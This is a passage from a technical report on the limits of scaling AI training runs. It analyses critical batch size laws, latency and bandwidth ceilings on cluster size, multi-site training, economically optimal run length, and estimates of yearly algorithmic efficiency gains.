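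The 17 million figure is the least certain because C^(1/6) gives only a growth rate, so the estimate also depends on a starting point. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume a batch of 4 million tokens in their simplified calculations. The table's starting point is the assumption that this batch size is right for a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a third of Gopher's training compute.

A different starting point gives a much higher estimate. Bergsma's formula gives a critical batch size of 9.7 million tokens for a compute-optimal model with 3.3 billion parameters, which takes 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP to train. If the critical batch size grows as C^(1/6) from there, it reaches 96 million tokens for the example run. The low figure of 17 million is therefore due more to the assumed starting point than to the slow growth rate.

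The critical batch size of 352 million assumes that 160 trillion is the minimum number of tokens. If the run instead processes 160 trillion tokens at the critical batch size, the minimum is 80 trillion and the critical batch size falls to about 256 million.

At 17 million tokens per batch, the example run would take 9.4 million steps. At 352 million, it would take about 450,000.

### How far the formulas reach beyond the data

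Zhang and colleagues fit their law to runs of at most about 25 billion tokens, so the example extrapolates it more than 6,000-fold in tokens. Bergsma and colleagues compared several batch sizes on up to about 140 billion tokens, but the example still uses more than a thousand times as many tokens and almost a million times as much compute.

Small changes in the exponent have a large effect when the law is extrapolated this far. If Bergsma's law is right at 30 billion tokens but the exponent is between 0.49 and 0.53 instead of 0.462, the critical batch size for the example run would be roughly 450 to 630 million tokens.

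Converting between definitions can also change the exponent. Zhang's 20% threshold includes a constant of about 300 sequences, which makes growth look slower because it raises the values for small runs proportionally more than those for large ones. Without that constant, the critical batch size calculated from the team's fits for five compute-optimal models rises from 1.1 million tokens for the smallest model to 5.7 million for the largest, an exponent of about 0.6 in the number of training tokens. Extrapolating to 160 trillion training tokens would give a critical batch size of more than a billion tokens.

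At least one set of published fits can't hold at this scale. Zhang's team also fitted laws for the batch sizes that require 10% and 50% more tokens. At 160 trillion tokens, the 10% law gives a larger batch than the 50% law, which is impossible because accepting more extra tokens can only allow a larger batch.

Laws for the optimal batch size are just as fragile. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* fitted a simple power law to Li's data with and without the largest token budget for each model size. Leaving those runs out lowered the exponent from 0.584 to 0.468. For the example run, this lowers the predicted optimal batch size from 93 million to 28 million tokens.

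An older experiment offers a modest check on Bergsma's law. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, was trained on about 85 billion tokens, for which the law predicts a critical batch size of about 12 million tokens. With a later training method for BERT, doubling the batch from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens brought no further speedup. This roughly matches the predicted limit, although the trade-off formula predicts that the doubling should still have cut the number of steps by about 29%.

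The OLMo measurements are also broadly compatible with the law. Merrill's team found a plateau of 16.8 million tokens, while Bergsma's formula gives 27 million for a run of 608 billion tokens. The two teams defined the critical batch size differently, so a gap of this size is not surprising.

### Batch sizes developers have used

Developers' own choices provide evidence from much larger runs. This table compares the largest disclosed pre-training batch with the critical batch size from Bergsma's formula, using the total number of training tokens as an approximation for the minimum:

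| Model | Training tokens | Largest batch (tokens) | Predicted critical batch size | Batch relative to prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 3 million | 39 million | 8% |
| Falcon-180B (2023) | 3.5 trillion | 4.2 million | 60 million | 7% |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 15 trillion | 16 million | 118 million | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 63 million | 117 million | 54% |
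| MiniMax-01 (2025) | 11.4 trillion | 128 million | 104 million | 123% |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | 67 million | 120 million | 56% |

Batch sizes grew much faster than the predicted limit, mostly because the early ones were far below it. Developers were able to increase the batch more than tenfold without reaching the critical size, but recent batches are much closer to it. Batch sizes can keep growing as quickly only if the critical batch size grows faster than Bergsma's law predicts or developers accept more waste.

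The batch size in a technical report is the developer's choice and may be far from the critical size. A company with fewer chips has less reason to use large batches, and one with a tight deadline may knowingly exceed the critical size. Still, the lowest estimate in the worked example, a critical batch size of 17 million tokens for a run of 160 trillion, is probably too low. If it were right, the critical size would presumably have been even lower for MiniMax's much smaller run. By the trade-off formula, training with MiniMax's batch of 128 million tokens would then have taken more than eight times the minimum number of tokens, and MiniMax is unlikely to have accepted that much waste.

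### Whether better optimizers raise the limit

LAMB, the large-batch optimizer used in the BERT experiment, adjusts the size of the update separately for each layer. It let its developers raise the batch from 65,000 to 4 million tokens and cut training from three days to 76 minutes. But 4 million was only a third of the critical batch size that Bergsma and colleagues predict for BERT. They think LAMB mainly fixed instabilities that developers now prevent in other ways, such as better initial parameter values and limits on the size of gradients. If they are right, LAMB let developers use batches that were already below the critical size but did not raise the critical size.

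Muon, the newer optimizer that needs fewer tokens than AdamW, is a more promising candidate. The experiments in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* used a variant of Muon and the same dataset as Bergsma's team, so a rough comparison is possible:

| Optimizer | Parameters | Training tokens | Increase in batch size | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
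| AdamW | 610 million | 12.1 billion | 0.5 to 2 million tokens | 0.029 |
| Muon variant | 208 million | 10.4 billion | 0.5 to 2 million tokens | At most about 0.004 |

The loss rose about seven times as much with AdamW, which suggests that the Muon variant tolerates larger batches. But the comparison isn't controlled. The models differ in size and design, and for each batch size the AdamW team tuned weight decay while the Muon team tuned the learning rate. The Muon experiments also stopped at 2 million tokens and compared batch sizes at only one training length, so they can't show whether the critical batch size grows faster with Muon or only starts higher.

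Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon and used a batch about the same size as DeepSeek-V3's. Either Moonshot did not need larger batches, or Muon's advantage is smaller at that scale.

Optimizers that use fuller information about curvature could raise the limit further. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph caution that calculating the curvature exactly is normally infeasible for large models. Approximations can make training unstable, since the curvature varies from place to place and can be near zero or negative.

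### Whether sparsity raises the limit

In a sparse model, each expert processes only some of the tokens in a batch. If each token goes to one of 32 experts and the tokens are spread evenly, a batch of 32 million tokens gives each expert 1 million. Each expert's gradient is therefore noisier than if it had processed the whole batch, which suggests that sparse models should benefit from larger batches.

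No one seems to have measured the size of this effect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave the question open. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* tests sparsity from 1 to 32, but with a fixed batch of 2 million tokens. The parameters that every token uses, such as those in the attention layers, still receive gradients from the whole batch, so the critical batch size may grow much more slowly than sparsity.

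Sparsity also affects the critical batch size indirectly, because sparse models are compute-optimal with more tokens per active parameter. At the same compute, Nesov's tripling of that ratio means 1.7 times as many tokens, which raises the critical batch size by about 29% under Bergsma's law. The number of tokens increases more than the batch size does, so a run at the critical batch size would need about a third more steps.

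## The largest run that can finish in a given time

Every step of a training run takes time, so the number of steps a run needs limits how large it can be. If Nesov's example run for 2026 had to finish in three months, each step could last at most 0.84 seconds with batches of 17 million tokens, or 17 seconds with batches of 352 million. Developers can shorten a step by adding chips, but each chip then does a smaller piece of the work. At some point moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, and eventually more chips don't make the step any faster.

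Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled both effects mathematically for three-month runs on H100s. The largest run that keeps chips at 80% or more of the utilization a single chip can sustain is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. The largest run that can finish in time with any number of chips is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

### How chips divide a step

Developers have four ways to divide the work of a step:

| Method | What each chip or group of chips gets | When chips have to communicate |
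|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A full copy of the model and part of the batch | Once per step, to combine gradients |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each weight matrix | After every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | When tokens pass from one group of layers to the next |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in a sparse model | In every layer that has experts |

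The number of chips is the product of the four divisions, so developers can use many chips by combining methods, without pushing any one method too far. The developers of Falcon-180B used 4,096 chips by dividing the batch 64 ways, the layers 8 ways and the matrices 8 ways.

Pipeline parallelism also leaves chips idle, because those with later layers have nothing to do until the first tokens reach them. Developers therefore split the batch into smaller pieces that follow one another through the layers. With eight groups of layers and eight pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle 47% of the time. With 64 pieces, this falls to 10%. A newer schedule eliminates the idle time if there are about twice as many pieces as groups.

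### When moving data takes longer than arithmetic

An H100 can perform about 10^15 multiply-and-add operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, but it can move only 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second to and from its main memory. It therefore has to perform about 299 of these operations for every byte it moves to use its full arithmetic capacity.

Multiplying two square matrices with d rows and columns takes d³ operations and moves 3d² bytes, since the chip reads two matrices and writes a third. That is d/3 operations per byte, so d has to be at least about 900 to keep the chip busy. If d is 450, the chip is idle half the time while data moves. The dimensions of Falcon's pieces were 12,288, 6,144 and 2,048, all well above 900.

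The same reasoning applies to communication between chips. The arithmetic in each piece of work grows with the piece's volume, while the data it exchanges with other pieces grows with its surface area. Cutting the work into smaller pieces reduces each piece's volume faster than its surface area, so the network eventually becomes the bottleneck.

A developer can speed up the run beyond this point by accepting lower utilization. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilization then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. At that rate, ten times as many chips would make the run about five times as fast.

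### The floor set by latency

Latency is the delay that remains no matter how small the task is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100. Sending results to other chips also takes microseconds, so they assume 9 microseconds in total.

Their simplified model has L layers with two multiplications each. A step has to go through the layers forwards and then backwards, which makes 4L multiplications in sequence. If each takes at least τ seconds, the shortest possible step lasts 4Lτ. A compute-optimal dense model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, so it needs 20N/B steps. The run has to fit into the available time T:

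4Lτ × 20N/B ≤ T

Solving for N gives the largest model that can finish:

N = BT/(80Lτ)

Its training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², which gives:

C = (3/160) × (BT/(Lτ))²

With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, three months and 9 microseconds, N is about 440 trillion parameters and C is 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The run would take 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each.

The limit grows with the square of batch size × time / layers. Doubling the time allows twice as many steps and so twice as many tokens, which suit a model twice as large. Doubling both tokens and model size quadruples the compute. Doubling the batch size or halving the number of layers has the same effect. A threefold error in any of these inputs changes the limit ninefold, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their estimate is good only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

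Latency reduces efficiency well before it makes a run impossible. A schedule that keeps every chip busy sends about 2L pieces of the batch through the layers, and each chip performs six multiplications per piece, so a step takes at least 12Lτ instead of 4Lτ. The limit is inversely proportional to the square of the step time, so tripling the minimum step time lowers the limit ninefold, to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

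The model also underestimates the number of steps. It divides 20N tokens by the critical batch size, but a run at that batch size needs twice as many tokens, and so twice as many steps. In three months, such a run could train an AI model only half as large, using about 1 × 10^31 FLOP to get the result that 6 × 10^30 FLOP would give with small batches.

Current runs are far above this floor, since a single multiplication in a large training run usually takes 1 to 10 milliseconds. But simulations of smaller runs show the same pattern. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) models a 70-billion-parameter model on H100s with a fixed batch of 1,024 sequences. Rearranging the work for speed and using eight times as many chips makes each step 3.75 times as fast, but more than doubles the chip time per step. Dividing the model further doesn't make the steps any faster.

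Latency has also slowed training in practice. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), a report on the Apertus models, describes how the fixed delays of many small exchanges added up and hurt performance at large chip counts, even when the network had spare bandwidth. The engineers reduced the problem by merging gradient exchanges into fewer, larger ones.

### Results for three generations of chips

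The formulas above treat the constraints separately, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main results come from a simulator that combines them. For a given training compute, it calculates the model's shape and batch size, then searches for the smallest cluster and the best division of work that can finish in three months. The baseline batch size is 4.2 million tokens for a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP and grows as C^(1/6).

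| Chip | Largest efficient run, dense model | Largest efficient run, sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |

The newer H100 has a lower limit than the A100 because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network bandwidth. An H100 finishes its work sooner and then waits for data. It is still the faster chip for any run that both can handle efficiently.

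At the H100's limit, a dense model would have about 13 trillion parameters and train on 260 trillion tokens. The baseline batch would be 27 million tokens, which leaves 0.8 seconds per step. The run would need 1.3 million H100s even if they all ran at their 8-bit peak. Its training compute would be about 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and about equal to Nesov's projection for 2028.

The results for sparse models are less certain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows with the square root of sparsity, which nobody has tested, and that sparse models need 20 tokens per total parameter. The simulator also leaves out chip failures, so its results are somewhat optimistic for clusters of this size.

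### What happens if batch sizes grow faster

The baseline result depends heavily on how batch size and depth grow. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the number of layers in the models Hoffmann's team trained grew roughly as N^0.27, which is C^0.135 in compute-optimal training. This is close enough to the C^(1/6) growth of batch size that they treat the ratio of batch size to layers as constant in their simple formulas.

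Their appendix covers the case where the ratio changes. Let α be the exponent for batch size minus the exponent for layers, both measured against training compute. The formula can be rearranged as:

C_limit = C₀ × (C_fixed/C₀)^(1/(1 − 2α))

C_fixed is the limit with a constant ratio, and C₀ is the reference run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The exponent exceeds 1 when α is positive, because a larger run can use a larger batch, which allows a still larger run. If α reached 0.5, there would be no limit.

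A middle case uses Zhang and colleagues' D^0.47 law, which is C^0.235 in compute-optimal training. That makes α 0.235 − 0.135 = 0.10, so the exponent in the formula is 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25. With C_fixed at 2 × 10^28, the ratio C_fixed/C₀ is about 67,000. Raised to the power 1.25, this makes the largest efficient run about 1.1 million times C₀, or about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which is roughly 16 times the baseline.

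That calculation changes only the exponent and keeps the baseline's starting batch of 4.2 million tokens. Zhang's law gives 7.8 million tokens for the reference run. Using it in full raises the result to about 1.5 × 10^30. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that the full simulator gives about 3 × 10^30 with this law. The table applies the formula to other laws in the same way:

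| Batch-size law | Batch for reference run (tokens) | Growth with compute | Largest efficient run by formula | Largest efficient run by simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.2 million | C^0.167 | 2 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Zhang's exponent, baseline start | 4.2 million | C^0.235 | 3 × 10^29 | Not simulated |
| Zhang's full law | 7.8 million | C^0.235 | 1.5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Bergsma's full law | 34 million | C^0.231 | 5 × 10^31 | Not simulated |
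| DeepSeek's exponent, baseline start | 4.2 million | C^0.327 | 2 × 10^31 | Not simulated |
| DeepSeek's full law | 14 million | C^0.327 | 1 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^33 |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph report that DeepSeek's law raises the limit by about three orders of magnitude in the formula and 5.2 orders in the simulator. The difference in starting batch size could explain most of that gap, since their formula used the baseline's starting batch size, while the simulator's result is close to what the formula gives for DeepSeek's full law.

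The starting batch size matters as much as the exponent. Batch size grows slightly more slowly under Bergsma's law than under Zhang's, but Bergsma's limit is more than 30 times higher because its batches start out larger. Part of the difference comes from Zhang's stricter threshold for extra tokens. Counting the extra tokens that Bergsma's threshold allows would lower Bergsma's limit to about 1.4 × 10^31.

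The figure of 3 × 10^33 FLOP should not be taken as a realistic limit, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat DeepSeek's law for the optimal batch size as a law for the critical batch size. This matters little below about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, where the batches that DeepSeek's law gives for compute-optimal dense models are smaller than Bergsma's critical batch size. At 3 × 10^33 FLOP, DeepSeek's law gives a batch of 26 billion tokens, while Bergsma's critical batch size is about 7 billion. If Bergsma's law still held at that scale, the run would need nearly five times the minimum number of tokens.

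Erdil and Schneider-Joseph themselves call the DeepSeek case "rather optimistic". They calculate that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. Under any law that puts the limit far above 10^30 FLOP, developers would run out of money before the difficulty of dividing the work stopped them.

The baseline is probably too low, since it implies batches much smaller than those MiniMax and DeepSeek have already used. The middle case of 3 × 10^29 is also a cautious estimate, because it combines a measured exponent with a starting batch size below the measured values.

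Using fewer layers would also allow a larger run, but there is less evidence about depth than about batch size. Hoffmann's team did not test whether the number of layers they chose was the best one. Epoch AI, in a study of what could limit training runs by 2030, cites experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance. Nobody knows whether a frontier model could be trained without those layers from the start. If it could, halving the depth would quadruple the largest possible run.

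### Epoch AI's latency estimates for 2030

The same Epoch AI study calculates the latency limit with different inputs. It assumes batches of 60 million tokens, the rumoured maximum for GPT-4, and runs of nine months. It counts four multiplications per layer in each direction, at 13.7 microseconds each when only the eight chips in one server communicate. That makes 110 microseconds per layer, which Epoch AI rounds up to 120. The largest model that could finish training in that time would have 700 trillion parameters and require 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

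This is within a factor of three of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. A batch 15 times larger and a run three times longer would together raise the limit about 2,000-fold. But Epoch AI lets depth grow with model size, so its largest model has about 900 layers instead of 100, and each layer takes more than three times as long. Those two changes lower the limit almost 900-fold.

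A cluster this large would also have to send results between servers while computing each layer. On a standard network, an exchange takes about 10 microseconds longer each time the number of servers in it doubles. Epoch AI considers a cluster of 300 million H100s in which 16 servers take part in each exchange. Each multiplication then takes 50 microseconds and each layer takes 400 microseconds, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10^30 FLOP.

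Epoch AI estimates that latency limits training runs to between 3 × 10^30 and 1 × 10^32 FLOP if batch size grows with the cube root of model size. Even the low end is far above the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030 given power and chip supply. Latency is therefore unlikely to stop the largest runs of this decade, though limited bandwidth could make them inefficient.

### Faster connections since the H100

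Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated H100s with better connections. NVLink is Nvidia's fast connection between chips, and in the baseline it links only the eight chips within a server. In their "global NVLink" case, every chip in the cluster has NVLink bandwidth to every other chip.

| Hardware | Largest efficient run, dense model | Largest efficient run, sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| H100 baseline | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
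| Latency ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| Global NVLink | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| Global NVLink and latency ten times lower | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and latency ten times lower | 9 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |

The two improvements together raise the dense limit 2,500-fold, but either alone raises it only 5- to 20-fold, because latency becomes the bottleneck once the network is fast enough, and network speed becomes the bottleneck once latency is low enough. A tenfold reduction in latency may be close to the best possible without a new kind of technology, because communication between chips would then take only a few times as long as reading from a chip's own memory. Epoch AI notes that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of chip performance.

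Nvidia has since extended NVLink from servers of eight chips to racks of 72. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for bandwidth limits gives a rough idea of the effect. It treats all the chips in a server as one large chip and models the connections between servers. If memory bandwidth keeps pace with arithmetic, the limit grows with the fourth power of a server's external bandwidth and falls with the square of its arithmetic speed.

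According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a rack of 72 GB200 chips has 28.8 terabits per second of external bandwidth. That is nine times the bandwidth of an eight-H100 server, and the rack's 16-bit arithmetic is about 23 times as fast. The fourth power of 9 divided by the square of 23 is about 12, so the largest efficient dense run rises from 2 × 10^28 to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate, since a twofold change in external bandwidth would change it 16-fold, but it suggests that the H100 limit is already out of date for developers with newer racks. The extra bandwidth doesn't raise the largest possible run, which depends on latency.

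### Training at several sites

Power is easier to find in several places than in one, so companies have begun to spread training runs across buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in a single building, but used more than 100,000 chips in several buildings for Llama 4.

Meta divides the batch between buildings and keeps tensor and expert parallelism within a small part of one building. Chips in different buildings then need to exchange only gradients and parameters, and can do most of this while still calculating. Only 11.3% of Meta's network traffic goes between buildings. The slowest 1% of messages take at least 85 microseconds between buildings and at least 40 within one.

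Those delays are longer than the few microseconds that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow for the network. Slower-than-average messages matter because a synchronised step has to wait for the last message to arrive. If every multiplication had to wait 40 microseconds, the largest possible run would shrink about 25-fold, to roughly 10^30 FLOP. That is too pessimistic as a forecast, since Meta had no reason to minimise latency for steps that last seconds, but it shows how much the limit depends on near-perfect networks.

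Longer distances cause less trouble than one might expect, because data-parallel sites have to synchronise only once per step. Epoch AI worked through a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP at 23 sites connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre:

- The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.
- Bergsma's law gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run needs about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, each can take 4.8 seconds.
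- A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. With links of 6 petabits per second, exchanging the gradients takes about 220 milliseconds in total, less than 5% of each step.
- The network would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the racks.

The plan works only if the batch can be that large. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline for dense models would give a batch of about 31 million tokens, so the run would need 64 million steps of 0.13 seconds each. Synchronising the sites would take longer than that. Their assumption about sparsity would raise the batch to about 130 million tokens, but synchronisation could still take more than a third of each step.

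For an even larger network, an 11,000-kilometre loop around the United States, Epoch AI estimates a delay of 110 milliseconds per step. A 300-day run with batches of 60 million tokens could then reach 6 × 10^31 FLOP. Passing data through the 900 layers of Epoch AI's largest model would also take about 110 milliseconds. A run with both delays could reach only about a quarter as much compute.

Bandwidth is the tighter constraint for such a network. A single current switch at each site would limit the run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expects that companies could build links of 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. According to *Multicluster training*, Microsoft has said that its network between AI data centres supports up to 400 terabits per second. The 23-site plan would need about 15 times that on each link.

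Researchers are also trying to relax the synchronisation requirement. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centres with less bandwidth and without keeping all chips in near-perfect sync. The limits above assume ordinary training, in which every chip uses the same up-to-date parameters, so they don't apply directly to such methods. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training over the public internet is technically feasible at frontier scale, but that such projects are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade to match the leading companies.

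### How long developers can let a run last

All the three-month limits rise if training can take longer. With a constant ratio of batch size to layers, extending the run to nine months raises the limits ninefold, to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP for the largest efficient run on H100s and 2 × 10^32 for the largest possible one. In the middle case, the efficient limit would rise about 16-fold, to 5 × 10^30.

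Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, argue that economics limits how long a training run is worth continuing. A developer who starts later can buy better chips and use better methods, and may overtake a rival whose run is still in progress. If the amount of useful training per dollar per month grows at a continuous rate g, and the developer has to finish by a fixed date, starting earlier gives more months of training but less from each month. Total useful training is greatest when the run lasts 1/g.

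Sevilla and colleagues concluded that training runs would last less than 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI later updated the inputs. If hardware improves 1.35-fold per year for the same price and methods improve threefold per year, the combined growth rate g is ln(1.35) + ln(3), or 1.4 per year. At that rate, the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold per year since 2020, based on 38 models. At that rate, training time would reach the economic limit around May 2027, although the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

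There is good evidence that developers don't choose the length of their runs the way this theory assumes. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tests the theory on 95 training runs. It finds that developers used chips averaging two and a half years old, which roughly doubled their cost per operation. Longer runs didn't use worse chips than shorter ones, which they would have if developers were trading time against hardware quality. Researchers in the EleutherAI community also said they don't plan around future chips or methods because both are too hard to predict.

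The theory fails partly because chips keep their value after a run ends. A company can use them for the next model or to serve customers, so starting late and using more chips costs much less than the theory implies. New chips also arrive every year or two rather than continuously, so delaying most runs by a few months would not make a better chip available.

Even so, the predicted limits fit the data reasonably well. The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months, which rules out only the strictest version of the theory, whose limit is 5.4 months. Commercial pressure alone may explain why no run lasted longer, since a company that trains for a year risks releasing an outdated model. Three months is therefore a sensible default for estimating the largest run, and nine months is a reasonable high estimate.

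The economic limit is most sensitive to how fast training methods improve. Epoch AI's interval for that rate is twofold to sixfold per year. The longest worthwhile run would be about a year at twofold and less than six months at sixfold.

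## Algorithmic efficiency and whether its gains depend on scale

How fast training methods improve affects both how long a run is worth continuing and how much a run of a given size can achieve. Researchers measure an improvement by its algorithmic efficiency gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the new method needs to reach it.

The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.000 for Gopher, which took 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP to train (counted as 6ND). It predicts the same loss for a model with 46 billion parameters trained on 910 billion tokens, which would take 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The better split between parameters and tokens therefore gives a twofold gain in compute efficiency.

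Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. With Gopher's methods as the reference, Chinchilla's training compute of 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP was about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute. Growth rates also multiply, so if training compute grows fourfold per year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold.

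The definition of algorithmic efficiency doesn't specify which result must stay the same, how large the runs are, or whether better data counts as a better method. Researchers have made different choices, which is one reason their estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold.

### Repeating an old result and reaching a new one

Better methods can let a developer match an old result with less compute or achieve something no earlier model could. Distillation mostly helps developers match old results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took about 3% of its training compute. But DistilBERT could only be distilled after BERT had been trained, so this 33-fold saving is a poor guide to the compute needed to surpass BERT.

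Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined both kinds of progress in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from its training compute, release period and developer. Progress shared across the field raised efficiency 7.5-fold between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5-fold per year.

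The compute needed to reach a particular score fell much faster. Among major developers, the compute of the smallest training run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. These figures track the most efficient model at each date, which may be efficient because of unusual data or tuning. Even after the regression accounts for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

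At the frontier, compute mattered more than algorithmic efficiency. Mertens' team attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the top early model, and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They put the growth in compute between the two at almost 5,000-fold, which is probably too high. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10^27, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But their main conclusion would still hold if the growth were a tenth as large, because in their regression 500 times as much compute adds 2.1 to the log-odds of a correct answer, while shared algorithmic progress adds 0.7.

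Differences between developers are harder to interpret. Microsoft's models appear 60 times as efficient as those of small developers. But Microsoft is known for training small models on synthetic data, and Mertens and colleagues count compute as 6ND, which excludes the compute used to generate that data.

### The regression behind the threefold rate

Many forecasts assume that methods become about three times as efficient each year. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 with a loss formula in which parameters and tokens become more valuable over time. In simplified form, with t in years:

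L = E + a/(N × e^(pt))^α + b/(D × e^(qt))^β

The yearly rates of improvement in how well models use parameters (N) and data (D) are p and q, respectively. Because compute is proportional to N times D, efficiency grows by a factor of e^(p+q) per year. The central estimate of this factor was 2.83, which means the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every eight months.

After a later data update, the 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold per year, which corresponds to halving times of 21 months and two months, respectively.

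The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, but some are ahead. If those developers also tend to have more compute, the regression can't cleanly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that true growth could be up to nine times slower than the estimate, a criticism that Epoch AI describes as potentially devastating. The formula also gives small and large runs the same gain, which later experiments have called into question.

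### Estimates from combined benchmarks

Individual benchmarks are of limited use for measuring long trends, because models soon reach nearly perfect scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the difference between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so two models can be compared even if they took different tests.

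They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from families of models that Meta trained with the same methods at different sizes. The value of b was then calculated for frontier models to measure how fast it rose. If b rises by Δb in a year, compute requirements fall by a factor of e^(Δb/k). With the average values Δb = 0.297 and k = 0.168, requirements fall about sixfold per year.

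| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

All three rates describe progress among frontier models, not just Meta's own. They differ because each family gives a different estimate of how much compute helps. A lower k means attributing less of the frontier's improvement to compute and more to methods. Ho and colleagues can't explain why k is so low for LLaMA 3.1 and trust that estimate less. The other two central estimates are fourfold and fivefold.

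Other analyses of the same data give quite different estimates. Estimating k from all models together gives 2.7-fold per year, although this probably attributes some of the improvement in methods to compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gives 20-fold. Directly comparing models of similar capability gives anything from twofold to 400-fold.

Comparing models directly can give very misleading estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains over short periods. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used around a fifth of the compute. If compounded over a year, a fivefold monthly gain would imply a 244-million-fold gain.

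### Looking for the missing gains

If methods really became thousands of times more efficient, it should be possible to identify the improvements responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to do this for the 22,000-fold gain that they attribute to the 2024 regression for 2012–2023. (At one halving every eight months, a gain of that size takes only 9.6 years, so the total and the rate don't quite match.)

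They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44 |
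| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, the function between multiplications | 1.17 |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05 |

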